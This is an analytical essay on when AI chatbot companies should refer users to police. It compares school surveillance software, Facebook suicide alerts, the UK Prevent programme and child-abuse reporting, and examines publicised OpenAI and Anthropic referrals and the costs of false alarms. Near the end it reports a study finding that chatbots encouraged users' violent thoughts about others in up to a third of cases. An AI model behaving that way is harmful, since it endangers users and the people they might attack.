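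Alert rates vary widely between school districts. In Vancouver, Washington, nearly 2,200 pupils, about 10% of enrolment, were the subject of an alert in a year, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 pupils, received nearly 500 alerts in four years, or about one a year for every 800 pupils. Vancouver's rate was about 80 times as high, which is surely too large a gap to be explained by differences between the pupils. Most of it must come from the software's settings and from which alerts each district counts, so a company's total number of flags is a poor guide to how many dangerous users it has.

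At Vancouver's arts school, about one pupil in four triggered an alert. The principal's office called in one girl there over a short story with a mildly violent scene. A counsellor at another school in the district defended even the false alarms, because they let her meet pupils she didn't know. Her defence is reasonable if a false alarm leads only to a chat with a counsellor.

Lurye describes a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose friends had teased her about her tan by calling her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she joked in the school's chat about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother says officers strip-searched her and kept her in jail overnight. A court confined her to her home for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and told her to undergo a psychological evaluation. Gaggle's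 chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said he wished the school had treated the message as "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment".

Anyone who judged the software by arrests or court orders would count that case as a success.

Another of Lurye's cases is closer to what a chatbot company does. A teenage girl in Florida joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the joke, the company told the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours. In the Tennessee case, someone could at least have asked teachers who knew the girl there what she meant, but a company has no one like that to ask.

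Gaggle claims, based on its own metrics, to have saved 5,790 pupils' lives between 2018 and 2023. The Associated Press found no independent research showing that such surveillance makes schools safer, according to Newsday.

### Suicide alerts on Facebook

In 2017 Facebook began using software to find posts and live videos by people who might be suicidal. Employees review the flagged posts and videos and can ask emergency services to check on someone. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, said in November 2018 that this work had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people worldwide in the previous year.

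That is more than four times the current pace of OpenAI's referrals. But Zuckerberg's figure covers only the people responders reached, not how many posts the software flagged, how many of the 3,500 were in danger, or what happened when the police arrived. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the legal scholar Mason Marks warned in 2019 that automated detection of suicide risk could lead to confrontations with the police or unnecessary involuntary hospitalisation.

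In Polk County's records, nearly 500 alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts. These took place under Florida's Baker Act, which lets the authorities require a mental health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others. Nobody has published how many of the 72 hospitalisations turned out to be necessary. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember such an evaluation as traumatic.

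Facebook had an easier task than a company looking for future killers. Suicidal intent is far more common than plans for a massacre, so at the same accuracy, a flag for suicide risk is much more likely to be correct. Facebook could also see worried replies from friends who knew the writer, which a private chat lacks. A mistaken welfare check may be unpleasant, but it treats the person as someone who needs help, whereas a user whom a company refers for violence becomes a suspect.

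### Prevent

Under Prevent, a UK government programme, people rather than software make the referrals. Teachers, doctors, police officers and relatives can refer someone they fear may be drawn into terrorism. Specialist police officers assess each case and pass some to a Channel panel of local officials and professionals. The panel can offer support such as mentoring, which the person is free to refuse.

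The Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025) reports what happened to the 8,778 Prevent referrals made in the year to March 2025. Police screened out 80% of them. Panels discussed 1,727 and adopted 1,472, or 17% of all referrals. The report records 767 people as consenting to support, just under 9%.

The adopted share rose from 7% a year earlier largely because the Home Office changed when it counts a case as adopted. It used to do so once the person consented, and it now does so when the panel makes its decision. An AI company could likewise make its referrals look more accurate by counting them as justified at an earlier stage.

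*Extreme right-wing ideology drives surge in referrals to UK anti-terror scheme* (Rennolds, 2026) reports that referrals rose further, to 10,293 in the year to September 2025. Panels adopted 1,810 of those cases, or 18%, according to STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high*.

Adoption doesn't confirm that someone was dangerous, since panels adopt some people to find out whether they are susceptible to radicalisation. Police directed 4,363 of the people they screened out to other services, mostly schools, health providers and councils, so being screened out doesn't mean that nothing was wrong. About a third of all referrals concerned someone with a recorded mental health condition or neurodiversity. Autism alone appeared in 14%, far above its share of the population, which suggests that teachers and others sometimes mistake autistic interests or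 bluntness for extremism. It could also mean that some autistic people are easier to recruit, and the statistics don't distinguish between these explanations.

Prevent's reviewers have also dropped the cases of people who later killed, as OpenAI's reviewers did with Van Rootselaar. Ali Harbi Ali's school referred him in 2014, and he murdered the MP Sir David Amess in October 2021, according to Anderson (2025), a report by the independent Prevent commissioner. Axel Rudakubana, who killed three girls in Southport in July 2024, was referred to Prevent three times between 2019 and 2021. A review found that officials had closed his file prematurely, according to The New Arab's *Referrals to UK's controversial Prevent scheme surge, with most involving children*. Both men attacked years after their referrals, so a test of imminence would have excluded them.

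Officials closed Rudakubana's case because he had no distinct ideology, according to Newswav's *Record number of referrals to counter-terror programme Prevent, figures show*. In the year to March 2025, panels adopted 4% of the 3,009 referrals with no identified ideology, compared with 34% of those about right-wing extremism. The low rate is partly a result of officers and panels looking for an ideology, the criterion that failed in Southport, so it doesn't by itself show that these referrals are less useful. For the same reason, an AI company can't tell whether its threshold is right by counting the cases its own investigators think met it.

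After the Southport attack, a Home Office review of Prevent's thresholds recommended clearer guidance on cases with little or no ideology. Eighteen months later, the National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) reported that panels were discussing more borderline cases, and that there was a growing risk of areas deciding them inconsistently. The auditors found evidence that the programme helps people who receive support, but called it "inherently difficult" to prove that the programme reduces terrorism. They gave no conventional verdict on value for money.

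Referral is probably harder for a chatbot company than it looks from Prevent's figures. A teacher usually knows the pupil, and Prevent looks for susceptibility to radicalisation, which is far more common than planning an attack. A wrongly referred pupil also doesn't get a criminal record.

### Reports of child abuse images

US companies that become aware of child sexual abuse material on their services must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that forwards reports to the police. Its CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Just over 300 companies sent nearly all of them.

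Software can identify known child abuse images very reliably. NCMEC's analysts check an image at least three times before they add its digital fingerprint to a list that companies can compare with uploads. Nobody could make such a list for threats, because the same sentence can come from someone planning a murder or from a novelist. Possessing or sharing an abuse image is also an offence in itself, while typing a violent sentence to a chatbot usually isn't.

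Even with these advantages, the police can't tell which reports matter most. For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 people, including police officers, prosecutors, defence lawyers and employees of NCMEC and of online platforms. Two indistinguishable reports may each describe someone who uploaded a single illegal image. When police investigate, one report leads nowhere, while the other leads them to a child whom the uploader is abusing. As with violent text, a detector can correctly identify the content without helping the police judge how dangerous the person is.

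NCMEC considered 49% of the 2022 reports actionable. The others lacked necessary information or contained images that people had already reported many times. For 2025, it counts 18.8 million reports with enough information for the police and 4.5 million without. These add up to two million more than the year's total, so any percentage calculated from them would be unreliable.

Estimates of the share of US reports that lead to an arrest range from 5% to 7.6%. An officer in one state estimated that 3.8% led to the rescue of a child or to contact with a child being blackmailed with sexual images. The remaining reports aren't all false alarms, because hundreds may concern one offender and the police don't have time to investigate every report properly. Grossman and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many reports would lead to an abuser if the police could do so.

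Much of the overload comes from poor reports. Companies leave out important details or send memes that are technically illegal but shared as jokes or in outrage, often without ticking the box for suspected memes. Reports from AI companies have been among the worst. In 2025, Amazon's AI business sent 1.1 million reports about possible abuse material in training data, with no actionable information about an offender or victim. More than half the reports from X.AI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and from Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, had too little information to show where the offence took place. NCMEC says that reports from Amazon and X.AI improved significantly in early 2026. If a company referred a user for planning an imminent attack but gave too little information to locate him, the police might not find him in time.

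After several US court decisions, NCMEC stopped opening many files that no one at the reporting company had confirmed viewing, and many police forces now get a warrant before opening them. This usually delays the search for the most serious cases. A chatbot company that reads conversations before referring anyone would avoid some of this delay.

The New York Times reported in 2022 on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his small son's swollen genitals because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the photographs, and the company reported him. The police investigated and concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore his account. The photographs matched the category the software was built to detect, and only his reason for taking them showed that he was innocent, while with violent writing the reason matters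 in nearly every case.

### Who checked the outcomes

The best available percentages measure very different things, so the 49% for abuse reports doesn't show that companies find abusers more accurately than teachers find future terrorists.

| System | Outcome counted | Share of alerts or reports | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaggle, Lawrence | A real issue of any kind | Just over a third | School officials |
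| Gaggle, Polk County | Involuntary hospitalisation | About 14% | Authorities using the Baker Act |
| Facebook | Responders reached the person | Unknown | Facebook's reviewers, then responders |
| Prevent, year to March 2025 | A panel adopted the case | 17% | Local panel |
| CyberTipline, 2022 | Enough new information to act on | 49% | NCMEC |
| CyberTipline, US reports | Arrest | 5% to 7.6% | Police |

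Most of these figures show how often the next person in the process agreed that action was needed. None is a positive predictive value for violence. Even an arrest can be a mistake, and an investigator may close a file on someone who later carries out an attack.

Prevent comes closest to checking what happened later. Officials review people at least 6 and 12 months after they leave Channel. But these reviews cover only people who went through Channel, so they don't show how many of the people the police screened out later did something violent. NCMEC encourages the police to report what became of its referrals, but the law doesn't require them to. School software companies don't disclose their false alert rates, so outsiders learn them only if a district keeps its own records.

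Even simple counts can be unreliable. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) found that about half of the companies it examined published meaningful and reasonably accurate figures on abuse reports. The others published nothing or had severe problems with their data.

### What a duty to report changes

In 2023 Tennessee passed a law that requires schools to tell the police immediately about any threat of mass violence against a school. The 13-year-old was arrested that August. A school that follows such a rule can't decide that a message was a stupid joke and deal with it without the police.

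The clearest figures on volume come from child sex trafficking. The REPORT Act of 2024 required US companies to report suspected trafficking and the online enticement of children, as they already had to report abuse images. Companies sent 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, more than 12 times as many, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC believes the new figure is closer to the real extent of trafficking. It may be right, but reports would also have risen sharply if companies had started forwarding every doubtful case. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing what share of reports led to a victim being identified or an arrest, before and after the law.

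Reports of online enticement of children are a better comparison with violent chats than reports of images are, because the evidence is often a conversation. NCMEC received 1.4 million enticement reports in 2025, about two and a half times as many as in 2024. In just over 800, or about one in 1,700, an offender had travelled to meet a child. The others aren't false alarms, because trying to entice a child is a crime whether or not the offender travels, but a chatbot user who only talks about violence has usually committed no crime.

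Fear of punishment can also lower the quality of reports. US companies can be fined for knowingly failing to report abuse material, but they lose very little by sending a useless report. In a trial in New Mexico in March 2026, state officials described many of Meta's reports as "trash". *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026) reports that Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, blamed federal law for the company's overreporting. The incentive he describes is real, though the explanation is also convenient for Meta. AI companies may soon have the same incentive if courts hold them liable for failing to refer attackers and nobody penalizes them for referring harmless users.

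A duty to report doesn't always make the number of reports rise sharply. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* found that abuse reports had grown steadily over a decade, largely because social media companies had more users. Referrals per user are likewise a better measure than total referrals of whether an AI company has lowered its threshold.

Prevent's figures begin in April 2015, the year Parliament made schools, health services and other public bodies take part, so they don't allow a clean comparison of referrals before and after the duty. But a review of UK counter-terrorism policy concluded that the duty had caused over-reporting, according to FE Week's *Statutory Prevent duty led to over-reporting of referrals in colleges, review finds*. Staff made some of these referrals because a lack of mental health and community services left them with "no other system in place" for young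 people with complex needs. AI companies face much the same problem when a user seems disturbed but not clearly dangerous.

Referrals can also rise without a new law. Counter Terror Business' *Prevent referrals at record levels* reports that Prevent referrals between the Southport attack and March 2025 were 34% higher than in the same period a year earlier. The Home Office warned against attributing the trend directly to the attack. But Anderson heard from across the country that referrals had surged after the publicity about Rudakubana's case, and they reached a record 3,287 in the first quarter of 2025. A teacher who has just read about a missed killer will probably refer pupils she would only have talked to a year earlier.

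The US duty to report abuse material applies only to what a company knows about, which depends on how much it scans. When EU privacy rules barred companies from scanning voluntarily in December 2020, reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58% until a temporary exemption allowed scanning again, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. The exemption expired in April 2026. If a law obliged AI companies to report every threat they found, a cautious company could therefore send the police everything its software flags, while another might scan less so that it had fewer threats to report.

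## Reported cases and the cost of a false alarm

Only a handful of AI companies' reports to police have become public in any detail. These cases show fairly well what can happen to a user afterward, but they are much less useful for judging how often the companies were right. This is partly because an arrest for making a threat doesn't show that the person would have carried it out.

### OpenAI's count

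The largest number comes from *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, a post that OpenAI's *Safety* page dates to 30 October 2026. OpenAI wrote that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026" and that these were helping to disrupt violent plots. As Rijo points out, the post doesn't break the figure down by country or agency, separate threats against particular people from broader plots, or give the number of arrests and charges. It also gives no figure for an earlier quarter, so readers can't tell whether referrals rose slightly, say from 180, or sharply, say from 20. A sharp rise could mean that OpenAI lowered its threshold, that its software improved, or that many more users started to describe violence.

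OpenAI supports its claim about violent plots with links to two news reports. One is about the Brazilian farmer accused of planning to kill his son. The authorities released him on 13 August after 54 days in detention, so OpenAI must have reported him by about 20 June, and his case can't be one of the 200 from the third quarter. The other report is about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Cyberstalking can be terrifying and sometimes comes before an assault, but most people wouldn't call it a violent plot. OpenAI may well have stronger examples that it can't discuss while the police are investigating.

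### Referrals that became public

In August 2026, a man in Florida repeatedly described violent crimes to ChatGPT, including plans to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI and police arrested him, according to OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents. The entry concludes that reporting him plausibly prevented harm. That seems fair, since he had a particular victim in mind and kept bringing her up. He may be the man in the South Palm Beach case.

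The other three known cases since August involve Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. On a Friday afternoon in August, a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises the police report, which The San Francisco Standard obtained. Anthropic banned the account and contacted the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. A spokesperson called this "our safeguards process working as intended". The man told the Standard that he had been joking. By 4 September, the police had not arrested him and he faced no charge.

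In the early hours of 26 September, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next night she wrote that she had got a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and staff read them and reported her, according to the arrest report described in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026). Deputies arrested her at home without incident. She later said she used AI like a diary.

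Prosecutors charged her on 30 September under a Florida law against written or electronic threats of a mass shooting or terrorism. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the charge as a second-degree felony, which is punishable by up to 15 years in prison in Florida. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant answers the charge, for 2 November.

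The most recent case began on 24 November, when a man in his 40s in Namyangju, near Seoul, annoyed by Claude's answers, wrote that he would come to Anthropic's headquarters and blow it up, and that he would send explosives by freight. Anthropic immediately passed his messages and user information to the FBI, which alerted the South Korean police, according to *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (김, 2026). Officers traced him through his IP address and went to his flat on 2 December, with a special operations unit on standby.

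The police found no explosives. The man told them that he had sworn at the AI as a joke because its answers irritated him, and they closed the matter on the spot. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) calls the visit a raid. He may still face legal consequences, because the authorities were still considering whether his messages were a crime, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026).

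| Company and place | What the police did | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Brazil | Arrested him | Released with an electronic bracelet after 54 days; denies guilt |
| OpenAI, Florida | Arrested him | Facing legal action in August |
| Anthropic, San Francisco | Took a report | No arrest or charge by 4 September |
| Anthropic, Florida | Arrested her | Felony charge; arraignment set for 2 November |
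| Anthropic, South Korea | Visited his home | No arrest; possible criminal liability under review |

As far as is known, none of these cases has led to a conviction. Even a conviction would not settle whether the referral was a false alarm. The Florida law punishes the threat itself, so a jury could find the woman guilty without deciding whether she would ever have gone near the sheriff's office. It would help to know whether deputies found a new gun, which would show that she had told the truth about the one thing in her messages that they could check.

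The South Korean man is the clearest false alarm of the five. He had no explosives, and his messages look like an outburst of temper. But nobody can prove he was harmless, and Anthropic had good reason to worry based on the text alone, because he had named a target and a method. That is more than Van Rootselaar seems to have done in June 2025.

The police reached all three Claude users only after a delay. The San Francisco police heard about the threat to Amodei more than three days after the man made it, the Florida arrest came up to four days after the first message, and the South Korean visit took eight days. A user who was about to attack could have done so in that time. These delays are hard to reconcile with a strict test of imminence, although most of the South Korean delay seems to have come after Anthropic's report.

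Two of Anthropic's three known referrals were about threats to Anthropic. A company is entitled to report such threats, and it knows more about its own building and staff than about a sheriff's office in Florida. Brinsa notes that days after the August messages, guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said that an executive would be killed. But the staff who judge such a threat may be judging a danger to themselves or their colleagues, so they will probably be less willing to give the user the benefit of the doubt. Outsiders could check for this if Anthropic published how often it refers users who threaten the company and how often it refers those who make similar threats against others.

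### Cases that led to lawsuits instead

The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge are the best-known result of a decision not to refer a user, but OpenAI faces other claims and investigations over violence by its users. These cases went wrong at different stages, and a lower referral threshold would not have helped in all of them.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced in April 2026 that he would subpoena OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. To judge OpenAI's part, investigators need to know whether its software flagged the accused man's questions to ChatGPT. If it didn't, the mistake was in detection, because no employee had a chance to refer him. Otherwise, they need to know who read the conversation and why that person didn't refer him.

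Bloomberg Government's report mainly covers a California lawsuit by a woman whose stalker used ChatGPT. She says OpenAI flagged the man for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated his account. The next day, a human safety team reviewed it. According to the complaint, the account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and named people he was targeting. She accuses OpenAI of failing to warn anyone named in the chats or to suspend his access.

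If that account is right, the software flagged him and the failure was in the human review, as it was in Tumbler Ridge. But the two cases were missed in different senses. A company that tries to predict killings could count a decision not to refer a stalker who never kills anyone as correct, while his victim would reasonably call it a failure. The lawsuit also raises the possibility of warning the people in danger directly. That could have helped the woman even if the police had been slow to act, though a mistaken warning would frighten the recipient and might ruin an innocent man's reputation.

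OpenAI also faces a lawsuit over a murder-suicide by a man who had talked extensively with ChatGPT. Google faces one over the death of a man who had talked to its chatbot Gemini. Court Watch reports that Google has asked the judge to dismiss the case. Google argues that Gemini referred him to a crisis line several times, and that when it tried to end one conversation for his safety, he replied that it had misunderstood him. The judge had not ruled at the time of that report.

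A reviewer should probably give very little weight to a flagged user's innocent explanation. The man in San Francisco said he was joking, the man in South Korea said much the same, and the woman in Florida said she was keeping a diary. Harmless people say such things because they are true, but someone planning an attack or suicide would say them too.

### What a mistaken referral costs

The mildest outcome for a harmless person is a visit from the police. In one South Korean case, officers came to a man's flat while a special unit waited nearby, because of something he had typed in anger eight days earlier. Some people would laugh about such a visit later, but others would be frightened for months, especially if their neighbours or children saw it.

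Police visits can also turn violent. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Contacts Between Police and the Public, 2018*, about 61.5 million US residents aged 16 or over had contact with the police that year, and about 2% of them experienced threats or use of force. Most contacts were things like traffic stops or calls for help, so the rate is likely higher when officers go to the home of someone who has reportedly threatened a massacre.

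Using data from eight US cities and one county, Laniyonu and Goff (2021), in *Measuring disparities in police use of force and injury among persons with serious mental illness*, estimated that people with serious mental illness were 11.6 times as likely as others to have police use force against them and 10.7 times as likely to be injured. These rates are per person and partly reflect more frequent encounters with police, so they don't show that any single visit is 11.6 times as dangerous.

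US police shoot and kill roughly 1,000 people a year, and about one in five had a known mental illness or showed signs of one, according to The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings. The total is about one death for every 60,000 people who have contact with the police. Suppose OpenAI makes 800 referrals a year and each leads to a visit by US officers. If the visits were as safe as the average contact, one would end in a fatal shooting about every 75 years. If they were 100 times as dangerous, there would be more than one death a year.

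Nobody has published the true rate, which could be anywhere in that range or outside it. It will depend heavily on what the company tells the police. Officers may approach with weapons drawn if they expect a gunman, but they might bring a mental health worker if they hear that the user seems confused and suicidal.

People have died because of false reports to police. In December 2017, a hoax caller in Los Angeles told police in Wichita, Kansas, that he had shot his father and was holding his family hostage. He gave the address of a man who had nothing to do with it, and an officer shot that man dead at his front door. A company's referral should be much more reliable than a hoax, because it is sincere and staff have read the evidence, but the officers at the door still have to rely on what a stranger has told them.

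Some mistaken referrals will lead to involuntary hospitalisation, as about one in seven of the alerts about school pupils in Polk County did. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, studied the effects of involuntary hospitalisation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Some doctors there hospitalise people much more readily than others, and chance largely determines which doctor a person sees, so the researchers could compare similar people who were and were not hospitalised.

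Among people whom some doctors would have hospitalised and others would have released, hospitalisation roughly doubled the chance of being charged with a violent crime within three months, and also the chance of dying by suicide or overdose. The finding comes from one county and doesn't apply to patients whom every doctor would admit. But many users whom a company reports in error will be borderline cases, and for them a referral could increase the danger it was supposed to reduce.

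An arrest does harm even if the charge later fails. The Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody and still can't go near his son. That may have saved the boy's life if the farmer is guilty, but if he isn't, a father and an eight-year-old have lost months together because of what he typed. *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) found that holding US defendants before trial made them more likely to be convicted, mainly because more of them pleaded guilty, and less likely to have a formal job later. So a guilty plea after a referral is weaker evidence of guilt than it looks, since some defendants may plead guilty to get out of jail.

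A record of the arrest can last for years. For *The Edge of Stigma*, Uggen, Vuolo and colleagues (2014) sent young men to apply for entry-level jobs in and around Minneapolis. Some reported a three-year-old arrest for disorderly conduct that had never led to a charge. Employers called them back about four percentage points less often than those who reported no arrest. An arrest for threatening a mass shooting would surely put off more employers than one for disorderly conduct.

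Publicity adds to the harm of a false alarm. Within a week of the Florida woman's arrest, technology sites such as Slashdot had spread her case to readers around the world (*Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement*, 2026). If the court drops the charge, far fewer people will hear about it. The police may also keep notes on someone they have cleared. If a company reports that person again, an officer could easily see two reports as twice the evidence, even if both came from the same habit of writing dark jokes.

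The user may also lose the account, even without a referral. This is usually a suspect's smallest concern, but it affects many more people than referrals do. The loss can be permanent even after the police clear someone, as it was for the father whom Google reported. Someone who loses a chatbot account may lose years of work or a manuscript. OpenAI has announced a milder option, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). The company may temporarily pause an account if ChatGPT ends several chats because the user is fixated on violence. A pause does less damage when the flag was a mistake, for example when the user is a novelist, and the company can undo it.

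A mistaken referral also takes up police time. Several officers and a special unit spent part of a day on the man in Namyangju, on top of the work the FBI and the Korean police did before the visit. If companies refer many more users, the police will have less time for each case, including those that involve a real threat.

Some of these visits may do good. A user who was never going to hurt anyone may be desperate, and a calm officer could get him to a doctor. But a company can't assume that a false alarm will work as a welfare check, because it doesn't control whom the police send or what they do.

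### Why individual cases can't set the threshold

News reports are a very unrepresentative sample of referrals. Suppose a company refers 200 users, and the police arrest 20 of them and clear the other 180. If reporters cover half of the arrests but only one in 90 of the cleared cases, they will publish stories on ten arrests and two cleared users. A reader who counted the stories would think that 83% of referrals lead to an arrest, when the true figure is 10%.

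The five known cases fit this pattern fairly well. Three led to an arrest, and the other two were unusually newsworthy because one user had threatened the head of a famous AI company and the other had caused an international police operation. If the police briefly visited someone OpenAI had reported and then left them alone, we will probably never hear about it, and that person may not even know that OpenAI reported them. At most two or three of the company's 200 referrals in the third quarter have become public, so outsiders know almost nothing about the rest.

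Threat assessors told Mother Jones that high-risk cases involving chatbots are increasing out of public view, although only a few attacks have happened. Their evidence is valuable because they hear about people who are never arrested, but they see only people who have already alarmed somebody. High-risk cases involving chatbots would also become more common even if chatbots had no effect on violence, because more people use chatbots, including people who worry their families.

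Missed cases are misleading in a different way, because after an attack anyone can write a rule that would have caught the attacker. For Van Rootselaar, the rule could be "refer every user who describes gun violence on three different days". This rule catches her by design, so catching her is no evidence that it would catch the next attacker. Even if OpenAI had written the rule beforehand, one success out of one would be compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 2.5% to 100%.

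Her case, like any study of attackers alone, doesn't show how many harmless people the same rule would catch. With 1.2 billion users, OpenAI would have to refer 12,000 people if one user in 100,000 fits the rule, and 1.2 million if one in 1,000 does. OpenAI could estimate the number by applying the rule to a sample of old accounts.

A referral might not have stopped her either. Mother Jones reports that the local police already knew about other worrying behaviour of hers. A report from OpenAI might have prompted them to act, or they might have just added it to the file. The argument that OpenAI should have called the police is still strong, because the call would have given them a chance to intervene. But attributing all eight deaths to a high threshold assumes that the police would have succeeded.

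A company could make the same mistake in the other direction if, after the visit in Namyangju, it decided to ignore threats from users who are plainly angry with the chatbot. That rule would have prevented the visit, but it would also miss anyone who really did want to bomb an AI company, since such a person would very likely be angry with the chatbot too.

Lawsuits also give a selective picture, because a company will learn a great deal from them about the attackers it missed but very little about the people it shouldn't have reported. Bereaved families know what they have lost, and their lawyers can demand the chat logs. A harmless person visited by the police may not know which company reported him or why, and would struggle to put a price on the harm.

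## Whether people confide less when they may be reported

A user who learns that a chatbot company may report him to the police might keep his violent thoughts to himself. This would be a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful speech or seeking help because they fear being watched or reported. If many users reacted this way, referrals could make attacks harder to prevent, because the software would have less to detect and some users would miss conversations that might have calmed them down.

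How much detection suffers depends on who stops confiding. The table uses the earlier example, in which software flags 90 of 100 future attackers and 1.2 million harmless people.

| Who stops writing about violence | Attackers flagged | Harmless people flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90 | 1,200,000 | 1 in 13,300 |
| A fifth of both groups | 72 | 960,000 | 1 in 13,300 |
| Half of the attackers | 45 | 1,200,000 | 1 in 26,700 |
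| Half of the harmless people | 90 | 600,000 | 1 in 6,700 |

A company that tracked only its share of correct flags would notice nothing in the second row, although it would miss 18 more attackers. In the last row, its flags would seem twice as accurate, but 600,000 harmless people would have stopped talking about something that troubled them.

Fear of being reported does more harm when it keeps people from talking to a chatbot that would have calmed them down. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found 82 messages in which users discussed violent thoughts about others. The chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of such cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, 17% and 33.3%. These logs concern people whose conversations had gone badly wrong, so they probably make chatbots look worse than usual. But if a chatbot is as likely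 to encourage a violent user as to calm him, he may be better off not talking to it.

### What chatbot users say

The closest studies cover chatbot users' views on privacy in general rather than on the police. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed 300 US ChatGPT users 30 invented cases each, in which someone had shared their conversations. The cases varied randomly in who received the conversations, why, and under what conditions. On average, participants rated the appropriateness of the sharing at 37.6 on a scale from 0 to 100.

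Users' ratings did not detectably depend on whether the recipient was a hospital or a government agency, or whether the purpose was to improve the product or fight terrorism. Users cared more about how the conversations were shared. Sharing them without telling users lowered the rating by about four points compared with asking for consent. Leaving in identifying details lowered it by two, and not anonymising the conversations lowered it by about one.

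A referral to the police has to identify the user, so it can't meet the last two conditions. But a company can tell users its rules in advance. This may help, because participants rated sharing about as appropriate when they were only told about it as when they were asked for consent. These effects are small, though, and none of the cases involved a threat. Many people who object to a company sharing their own chats would probably accept a report about someone planning a murder.

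Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, asked more directly about willingness to confide. Their 354 US participants used chatbots for emotional or social support at least once a month. Each rated how four of nine privacy controls would change their willingness to discuss anxiety, depression or relationship problems. Controls that let them delete what they had written increased willingness the most, although many participants doubted that the controls would work as promised.

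People who would confide more if they could erase a conversation would presumably confide less if a company might send it to the police. The study didn't vary the possibility of reporting, so it doesn't show how much less. It also found that an extra login step made people less willing to use the chatbot, even though they thought it protected them, because it got in the way when they were upset. A long warning about referrals could put people off for the same reason, regardless of its content.

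In an experiment in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), participants talked to a chatbot presented as either a stranger or someone familiar. Those who talked to the stranger often said they were willing to open up because the chatbot did not keep or share their data. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people, some participants found chatbots more private than talking to a person, but one feared that a chatbot was "somehow hooked up to the government" to track transgender people. People with the most reason to distrust the authorities may be the first to stop confiding in chatbots, whether or not they are dangerous.

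### Patients who hide suicidal thoughts

The evidence is better for suicidal patients, who often know that a doctor or therapist may act on what they say. For *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* (2019), Richards and colleagues interviewed 26 patients of a health system in Washington State who had attempted suicide within 60 days of answering on a questionnaire that they had no thoughts of self-harm.

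Some patients had hidden their suicidal thoughts because they feared stigma, an overreaction or losing control over what happened to them. One said, "I just didn't want anybody to freak out", and described worrying about handcuffs, sirens and a call to his wife. But many said they had not been suicidal when they answered, and about a third had been drinking at the time of the attempt. A promise of confidentiality would have changed little for patients who were not yet suicidal, because they had nothing to hide, and the same is probably true of some attackers.

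*It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2020) reports on 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent said they feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalisation, which some expected even for mild suicidal thoughts. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat were reduced or controlled. The study suggests that therapists should explain clearly what does and doesn't lead to hospitalisation, since clients may have exaggerated ideas about it.

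Research using phone apps comes closer to chatbots. In *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, participants had repeatedly reported on their thoughts through their phones. Asked what would make them more comfortable reporting suicidal thoughts, 23 of 43 said they would feel fully comfortable only without certain safety procedures, such as a check-in by a researcher, a visit from the emergency services or hospitalisation. Three said that knowing the team would check in made them more comfortable. The same safeguard can therefore discourage some people from confiding while reassuring others, although many more people in this group wanted fewer safeguards.

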